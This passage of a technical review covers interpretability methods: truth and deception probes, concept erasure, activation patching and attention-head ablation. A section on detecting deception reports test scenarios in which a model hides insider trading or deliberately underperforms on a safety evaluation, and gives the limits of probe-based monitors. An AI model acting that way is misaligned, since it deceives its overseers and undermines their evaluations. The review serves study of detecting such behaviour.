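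The first term penalises inconsistency, since exactly one of the two answers should be true. The second penalises a probe that avoids inconsistency by answering 0.5 every time. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues first normalise the activations of the yes-texts and the no-texts separately, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word "yes". The probe was about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, averaged over six models and ten data sets.

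But nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair satisfies the loss. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into the prompts, the method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer.

### Why negation broke the early probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements generalised poorly to negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". They also found that consistency probes could reach a low loss while classifying statements badly.

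Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth occupies two dimensions, which one can write as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ is a second direction, whose true and false ends are reversed for negated statements.

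A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum $t_G + t_P$, because p is always +1. If $t_G$ is (1, 0), $t_P$ is (0, 1) and μ is zero, the probe's weights are (1, 1). A true negated statement lies at (1, −1) and a false one at (−1, 1), so both score 0 and the probe cannot distinguish them. If $t_P$ were longer than $t_G$, the probe would classify true negated statements as false.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes this known confound by making it possible to separate $t_G$ from $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues' classifier combines the general truth direction with another direction that indicates whether the statement is negated. It reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies. The two-dimensional pattern appeared in several families of models, but other confounds may remain.

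### Detecting deception

A model's answer is deceptive if the model gives it despite having information to the contrary, so a probe for deception must detect more than false statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another contained answers from simple role-playing scenarios. They averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of each response. The test scenarios were more realistic, and included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

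The probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one with a probability (the AUROC) between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing gives 0.5. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary, unrelated chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Even so, most of its alarms could be false in everyday use. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then in 100,000 responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that such probes are promising but not yet a robust defence.

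Studies from 2026 disagree on how well deception probes transfer to new settings. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small model's honest and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on others, such as history. In the best case, transfer was perfect. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this template instead of deception. Ruling this out would require the probe to succeed on lies in another format.

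*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found much less uniformity. The system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to kinds of deception improved it by 0.108, though the second figure depends on choosing the best match with hindsight. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching also helps when developers know the kind of deception in advance. These results are useful to a developer worried about a particular threat, but they are evidence against a single direction for deception.

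Probes already monitor models that the public uses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google describe probes that detect attempts to use the company's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Earlier designs often failed when prompts were much longer than the training examples. New ways of combining scores across tokens helped with long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data to work in other new settings. Google pairs the probes, which need little compute, with slower language-model classifiers. These probes detect misuse by people, so their deployment is little evidence of whether probes can detect when a model lies.

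### Truth, common opinion or the coming answer?

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might represent truth, what people usually say, or the answer the model is about to give. These agree on most simple facts, so a probe trained on such facts could have learned any of them.

| Statement and instruction | True? | Widely repeated? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", answer honestly | Yes | Yes | "True" |
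| "Paris is in France", answer falsely | Yes | Yes | "False" |
| "People use only a tenth of their brains", answer honestly | No | Yes | Could be either |

Marks and Tegmark ruled out one simple version of the second possibility, that the direction just measures how probable the text is. Among their negated statements, the true ones were often less probable than the false ones, because "Paris is not in" can end truthfully with almost any country, so each ending is unlikely. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text were also poor at classifying statements as true or false. But a statement can be improbable as text and still agree with what most people believe. To separate truth from common belief, researchers need popular errors that the model can be shown to identify as errors, and statements about cities include few of these.

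Researchers can tell a model to lie to test whether a probe detects truth or the answer the model is about to give, provided that the probe was trained on honest answers or a mixture of honest answers and lies. If all its training examples come from a model that always lies, every true statement goes with the answer "False", and a probe for truth is the same as a probe for the answer with the sign reversed. Burns and colleagues found that their probes remained accurate when prompts led models to give wrong answers, which suggests that the probes were not just detecting the coming answer. But Long and colleagues, cited in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), could predict a model's answer from its activations whether they had told it to be truthful, neutral or deceptive. They also found that instructions to deceive change the representations related to truth.

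The grid-crossing models studied by Dimofte and colleagues make it possible to separate the model's next move from the layout of the grid more cleanly. The researchers trained one probe to predict the move and another to predict whether the goal lies to the left or right, a label they read off the grid. The two labels sometimes differ because a wall can force the model to move away from the goal. Both were easier to decode at the tokens most closely tied to direction.

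Tiwari and colleagues examined Bürger and colleagues' truth probe in Google's Gemma 2 9B after telling the model to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

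Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating the same number of directions that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. The shared directions affected answers more partly because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them for that, so the size of the effect is less informative than the way the answers changed. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. The model had been right 40% of the time despite its instructions, and ablation did not make it more accurate. The shared directions therefore seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

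## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, deliberately created such a case. They trained models on a task for which a certain property was useless, then found that property with a probe.

They took MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues had used with BERT, and kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. A model trained on these pairs gains nothing from tracking tense, because tense never varies. A probe on one such model nevertheless distinguished past from present tense in other sentences with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a similar model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The probe could not rely on memorised verbs, since those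 in its test data were new to it. (The software that sorted the pairs agreed with reference labels for tense only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped in.)

Much of the information about tense came from the initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When training began with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training pairs. Ravichander and colleagues also trained models to decide whether two strings start with the same letter, and inserted a stray "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in models with shorter activation vectors.

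These networks were small, and none was a transformer. A language model has a much broader task, and information about tense or grammar is bound to help with it at some point. The better question for a language model is therefore whether the information in a particular layer affects what the model computes afterwards.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT by removing a property from its final layer and measuring how much worse it became at predicting words. They began by training a linear probe for the property. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction w, and the researchers subtracted the part of each activation h that lies along it:

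$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The product w · h′ is zero, as it is for every word after this step, so the probe gives every word the same score. A new probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the researchers trained one on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and continued until new probes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. This is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

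BERT's activations have 768 entries. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of words correctly, but its input included those words in this test, so it only had to reproduce them. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
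| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was far more accurate than guessing, which would score 59%, yet removing the property did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the drop in prediction accuracy is a rough measure of importance because it also depends on how many directions the researchers removed. But the phrase-start result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode from a layer without being used there, although BERT may have used phrase starts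 in an earlier layer.

BERT predicted 57% of words correctly when Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in its original training. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech from its representations lowered this to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it to 55%. Accuracy fell mostly on grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, with BERT predicting "rotate" instead of "and" in one case, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to decode is therefore not always the one where removing it does the most harm.

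During training, how well a probe decodes a property can also diverge from how sensitive the model's loss is to that property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much small changes along the directions probes had found affected the loss of two Pythia models. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while decodability levelled off at a high value.

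### Incomplete removal and damage to other information

The comparison with random directions shows that it matters which directions are removed, but not that these directions carried only the property in question or that the property is gone. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had evidently recovered the information from traces that linear probes could not detect.

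Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, examined how removing a concept damages other information. Their main example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from an activation that also records gender. Suppose the activation's first entry is positive for one profession and negative for another, its second entry records gender, and the classifier uses only the first. If profession and gender are correlated in the probe's training data, a probe for gender may learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

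The activations for two people in the same profession might be (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the slanted direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The classifier now misclassifies the first person's profession, and its answers depend on gender, which they did not before.

A probe trained to detect gender can also rely on profession, even when gender alone would give it perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove this for probes trained to keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If profession also separates those examples, including it increases that distance.

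They then tested classifiers that could not have relied on a property because it never varied in their training data. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Repeated projection reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. The random control would not have exposed the mistake, since a random direction is unlikely to line up with the correlated information. Training the probe on data without the correlation is a better safeguard, and in this experiment it prevented the drop to random guessing.

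Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. After removing a property, they gave BERT the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing the grammatical relations had destroyed other information as well.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door" and edited its representation of whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. Separately trained probes then checked whether the edit had worked (completeness) and whether it had left the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged (selectivity). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of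 the two scores, so it is low if either is low. The table gives results for the final layer.

| Method | Effect on the activation | Completeness | Other noun unchanged | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes it until a non-linear probe gives the other answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions of linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
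| RLACE | Removes a small set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that, after the removal, the checking probe still assigned one answer a probability of about 83% on average, instead of 50%. AlterRep used the same linear probes as INLP but replaced "singular" with "plural" instead of erasing both, and BERT then predicted the wrong verb form nearly every time. The edits to Othello-GPT's board also replaced one value with another. In layers 1 to 9, non-linear replacements such as FGSM were the most reliable, but no method was reliable in every layer.

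Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it produces activations that don't correspond to any possible sentence. "Boys" can replace "boy", but no English subject lacks number altogether. The probes used for checking weren't trained on such activations, so their errors may explain some of the low completeness. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model, and reports a new replacement method with perfect completeness and higher reliability than competing methods in all but one set of tests.

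### Exact linear erasure

INLP removed 264 directions to erase 12 parts of speech. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) implies that 11 would have been enough. By this theorem, a constant guess achieves as low a loss as any linear classifier if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. This holds for all convex losses, including the one used for logistic regression. When the average activations are equal, a linear classifier's average output is also the same for every label, and with a convex loss, variation around that average never helps.

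The method named after the paper makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d$$

Here d is the difference between the average activations for the two values of the property, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction estimates how much of the property is in h, and the formula subtracts that amount along d.

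Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is the property, +1 or −1, plus an unrelated quantity n, and the second is n alone. The average activations for the two values of the property differ only in the first entry, so projecting out that difference would set the first entry to zero and lose its copy of n. LEACE instead estimates the property as the first entry minus the second and subtracts only that estimate from the first entry, which leaves (n, n).

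Making the averages equal does not remove all traces of a property. Suppose a score is 0 for every verb, +1 for nine nouns in ten and −9 for the tenth. Nouns and verbs both average zero, but a randomly chosen noun scores higher than a verb nine times out of ten. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover such rankings. It does not cover non-linear classifiers either, and a transformer's later layers are non-linear. The LEACE paper therefore proposes erasing the property at every layer in turn.

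Exact erasure also inevitably damages some correlated information. If one profession is more common among women, the part of the activations that encodes profession has a different average for women and men, and erasing gender by making the averages equal has to change that part too. A variant called SPLINCE limits this damage by preserving the covariance between the activations and the labels of the main task.

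### Can an edit create the effect it seems to reveal?

Replacing a value has a different weakness. Researchers often test a direction v by running a model on prompt A, recording how far the activation lies along v, and setting that one quantity to the same value in a run on prompt B:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

If the model now answers as it would for prompt A, v seems to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this conclusion can be wrong.

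Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later component reads it. The second would change the answer if it became positive, but it is 0 for both prompts. Copying the whole activation from A to B changes only the first entry, so the answer stays the same. But copying only A's value along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 changes B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the answer. The edit uses a difference in the unread entry to activate the second entry, which is normally inactive.

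Feed-forward layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In the smallest GPT-2, a matrix maps each layer's 3,072 unit activations to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the units have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that influence how a model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. In a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found almost irrelevant to this task, they found a direction that appeared to encode the names' positions. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, which further experiments confirmed.

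The same algebra can also be read as showing that both directions carry the information and normally cancel out, and that the edit stops them from cancelling. In the example, the second entry equals the value along (1, 1)/√2 minus the value along (1, −1)/√2, divided by √2. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible, because such a cancelling pair would probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two components exchanging information. Wu and colleagues, who had used similar searches, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would also rule out sensible explanations.

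The disagreement is partly about what "carrying information" means, and the edit would give the same result under either meaning. A researcher can still check whether copying the whole layer has any effect, and whether v still has an effect after removing the part of it that later components ignore. In the example, copying the whole layer has no effect, and neither does v once that part is removed.

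### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only properties that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. It rewrites each activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where b is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions, often many thousands of them, and the $f_i$ are strengths that are never negative. In a basic version, training lowers the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so each activation uses only a few directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these could be the nearly perpendicular directions in which the model stores its properties. Barez and colleagues date the first use of the method on models with billions of parameters to around 2024.

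Someone must still work out what each direction found by a sparse autoencoder stands for. Barez and colleagues also list faults in the method, including directions that never become active, duplicates, and results that change with the random seed. It is unclear whether sparse autoencoders improve on simpler tools. Tiwari and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), which found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently do better than ordinary probes. They also cite evidence that directions learned with labels can give better control over a model's behaviour.

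Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for taking a probe apart. If w is the probe's weight vector, then, apart from a constant, its score is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A learned direction thus affects the probe's output only if it is both aligned with w and active. This helps explain why, in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on the truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, ablating directions that ranked high only for the probe changed far fewer answers than ablating those that also ranked high for the model. The table compares ablating sets of 16 directions with ablating the probe's entire direction.

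| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's entire direction | 18.1 |
| 16 directions that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| 16 directions ranked high for both probe and model | 12.1 |
| 16 directions most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 directions to which the model's answer is most sensitive | 5.4 |
| 16 random directions | 0.8 |

The probe's direction affects the model's answers, and 16 well-chosen directions account for nearly all of the effect. Alignment with the probe was a poor way to choose them because it ignores whether a direction is active. The shared directions had more effect than the most aligned ones, even though they made up less of the activation (5.7% of its length against 13.9%) and removing them was therefore a smaller change.

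The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the directions on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared directions then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only directions 8.5%. The study covers one layer of one model, and its sparse autoencoder reproduced the activations only approximately.

### Equally decodable, but not equally influential

The gap between decoding and influence varies from model to model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" in four models and five domains. They estimated a direction for each category, such as "part of Japan", and tested whether the directions identified the right category for new items. They then tried to use the directions to change the model's answers. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the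 direction for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

The table gives success rates in percent. The averages cover locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms.

| Model | Decoding, average | Editing, average | Decoding, organisms | Editing, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85 | 57 | 90 | 65 |
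| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 49 | 75 | 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82 | 41 | 81 | 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78 | 30 | 80 | 12 |

The categories are about equally easy to decode from Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but edits succeed far less often in Qwen3 14B. Success depended on the direction of the edit, since random changes of the same size worked only 0.14% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 14B may still use the categories despite the low success rate, by relying on a non-linear form of the same information or on another copy of it.

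Some edits also changed related answers consistently. After Sakata and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B's representation of Tiberias to move the city from Israel to Morocco, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. This is better evidence than a single changed answer that the edited direction belongs to a representation the model uses. However, directions learned in one domain seldom changed the model's answers in another, even though they often decoded categories there.

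Probes can find information in a different part of a model from the information that affects its answers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that use one pathway to understand images and another to generate them. The researchers gave the models only text and partly removed a direction derived from the generation pathway. This reduced accuracy on spatial problems, such as following directions on a grid, by 17 points more than on logic problems in BAGEL and by 8 points more in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but none of the removals the researchers tried there selectively affected accuracy on spatial problems.

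## How is an attention head ablated, and what does the change in performance measure?

To ablate an attention head, a researcher removes everything it contributes and measures how much worse the model does. Editing a direction in the activations requires finding that direction first, usually with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, but head ablation doesn't need this step. The method spread after researchers ran into problems with an easier one, looking at what heads attend to.

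### From reading attention to removing heads

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights, which sum to one and each belong to a particular word, explain a classifier's output. The classifiers read a text with a recurrent network, gave each word a weight, and decided from the weighted sum of the word vectors. One classifier rated a film review as negative with a high weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights and found a set that favoured "was" but left the predicted probability that the review was positive at 0.01. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the sensitivity of the output to that word averaged only 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler classifier that did not mix neighbouring words into each word's vector.

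Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too unconstrained, because it changed the weights for one text at a time without checking whether any trained network would produce them. They instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, and found that the weights could not differ as much. They then tested different sets of weights in a classifier that sees each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, it scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal ones. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter, although on a second medical task the alternative weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide one possible explanation, but not the only one.

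*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate was mostly about networks with a single attention mechanism. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. A head's attention weights show which tokens it copies from, but not what it copies or whether any later component uses the result. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Two heads in its first layer focused their attention equally sharply, but ablating one had a noticeable effect and ablating the other had almost none. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the resulting change of method as a move from observing correlations to testing causes.

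### What to put in the head's place

Later components still read the residual stream when a head is ablated, so every ablation replaces the head's output with some other value. Researchers use five main kinds of replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last one in the table.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers | Distance from normal activity |
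|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | How does the model do with no contribution from the head? | Often large, since the head may never produce zero |
| Mean | The head's average over many inputs | Does it matter that the head responds to this particular input? | Usually smaller, but perhaps no input produces the average |
| Resample | Its value on another input, chosen at random | What if the head responded to the wrong input? | The value is normal but may contradict other components |
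| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that differs in one respect | Does the head carry the information that differs? | Small if the inputs match closely |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without the head's information? | An artificial value, chosen to disturb little |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that adds the same vector for every input could therefore seem essential under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation.

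The choice matters even when a head carries only one piece of information. Suppose a head's result is 13 if the subject of a sentence is singular and 7 if it is plural. A later component subtracts 10 and uses the difference as the log-odds of a singular verb, so the model gives the right verb form a probability of 95%. If half the subjects are singular, the average losses are as follows.

| Replacement | Average loss (nats) |
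|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Mean (10) | 0.69 |
| Resample (7 or 13 at random) | 1.55 |
| Counterfactual (the value for the other number) | 3.05 |
| Zero | 5.00 |

Replacing the head's output with its mean removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, so the model's prediction no longer depends on it. If the output is set to zero instead, the log-odds are −10, and the model assigns almost all the probability to plural for every subject. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing", and only the effect of deletion measures what the head contributed.

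Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation gives the smallest increase in loss of any replacement that ignores the input. A randomly drawn replacement gives an expected loss equal to the average over the possible values, which cannot be lower than the loss for the best value. Any increase beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing. There is no formula for the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

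They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation increased loss by 11% as much as zero ablation did, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the increase under the older methods was therefore damage done by the replacement. Optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing, because perhaps no constant is completely neutral.

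The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. It argues that this can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds.

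### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second but inserts one component's activation from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activation was enough to restore the clean prompt's answer.

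To measure partial effects, researchers often use the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before softmax, and LD is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 75% of the difference.

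Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, is a form of ablation that tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose a later component needs signals from both head A and head B, or can work with either one.

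| The later component needs | Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Restore A alone in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | The answer is lost | Nothing changes |
| Either A or B | Nothing changes | The right answer returns |

Testing in only one direction would miss A in one of these cases, so researchers need to test in both directions or patch A and B together.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because a component can be sufficient and still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Restoring only the unit's activation brings back the answer, because the saved activation already includes the effect of the head's output.

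In the table-reading model, Gupta and colleagues found that a head can be most necessary in one layer and most able to restore the output in another. On a simple arithmetic data set, ablating the head in one position did most harm in the first layer, while patching the head in the same position restored most six layers later. (Heads in the same position in different layers have separate parameters, so these are really two heads.)

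The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can find components that identify the landmark or recall its city, but not components that recognise the sentence as English, because both prompts are English. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching over zero and mean ablation because it targets only what differs between the prompts, whereas zeroing a head disrupts everything it does.

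Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing those words with similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, noise made a group of feed-forward layers seem two to five times as important for recalling facts as word replacement did. On the task with Mary and John, researchers would identify different heads depending on the method, and with noise, one head that normally helps the model appeared to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words instead.

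### One head at a time or several together

The effect of removing two heads together rarely equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If head A passes information to head B, removing either might raise the loss by 1 nat, and removing both might also raise it by 1 nat. If B can perform A's function, removing either alone might not change the loss, while removing both might raise it by 1 nat. Kadem and Zheng conclude that a head's importance in such cases depends on which other components are present.

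Both patterns occur in practice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five heads, then the rest of their group, then the whole group. In several models, the effects of the first two removals added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing heads one by one did not identify any single specialised head, so it removed many at once to allow for interactions. When it removed more than half of the heads at a time, it needed fewer heads to account for the model's behaviour.

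### The first large head-removal experiments

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in BERT and in a transformer that translates English into French. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations. The full model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 heads that process the English sentence changed this significantly when removed alone, and four of those eight removals *improved* it. (With 96 tests at the 1% level, about one significant result would be due to chance.)

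They then removed all the heads in a single layer except the best one. BERT's performance did not drop significantly, whichever layer they reduced. The translation model also performed well with most layers reduced this way, but its score fell by 13.56 points when they reduced the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input.

Most heads were dispensable one at a time, but removing many from throughout the model had a larger effect than the single removals suggested. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss was to a small change in each head's strength, then removed them starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT with no noticeable drop in performance, but beyond that performance fell sharply.

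In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by letting the model adjust. They multiplied each head's result by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_{i} P(\text{gate } i \text{ is open})$$

A larger λ closes more gates. In an English-to-Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates on the heads that process the English sentence lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, a model with only 4 of the 48 heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

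The heads that remained longest tended to have a recognisable role. Some attended to the next or previous word at least 90% of the time, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads in all these roles. As Voita and colleagues removed more, some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

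A head that can be removed with little loss in performance may still do something in the original model. If the model is trained further after the removal, the score measures how well the remaining heads can learn to compensate. Without further training, another head may already perform the same function, or later components may compensate for the loss. The head may also matter too rarely to noticeably affect an average. If it matters in only one sentence in 200 and removing it lowers accuracy on those sentences by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point.

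The results also don't imply that developers could build the model with fewer heads from the start. When Voita and colleagues trained models from random parameters with the same few heads that had survived pruning, most translated worse than the pruned models.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

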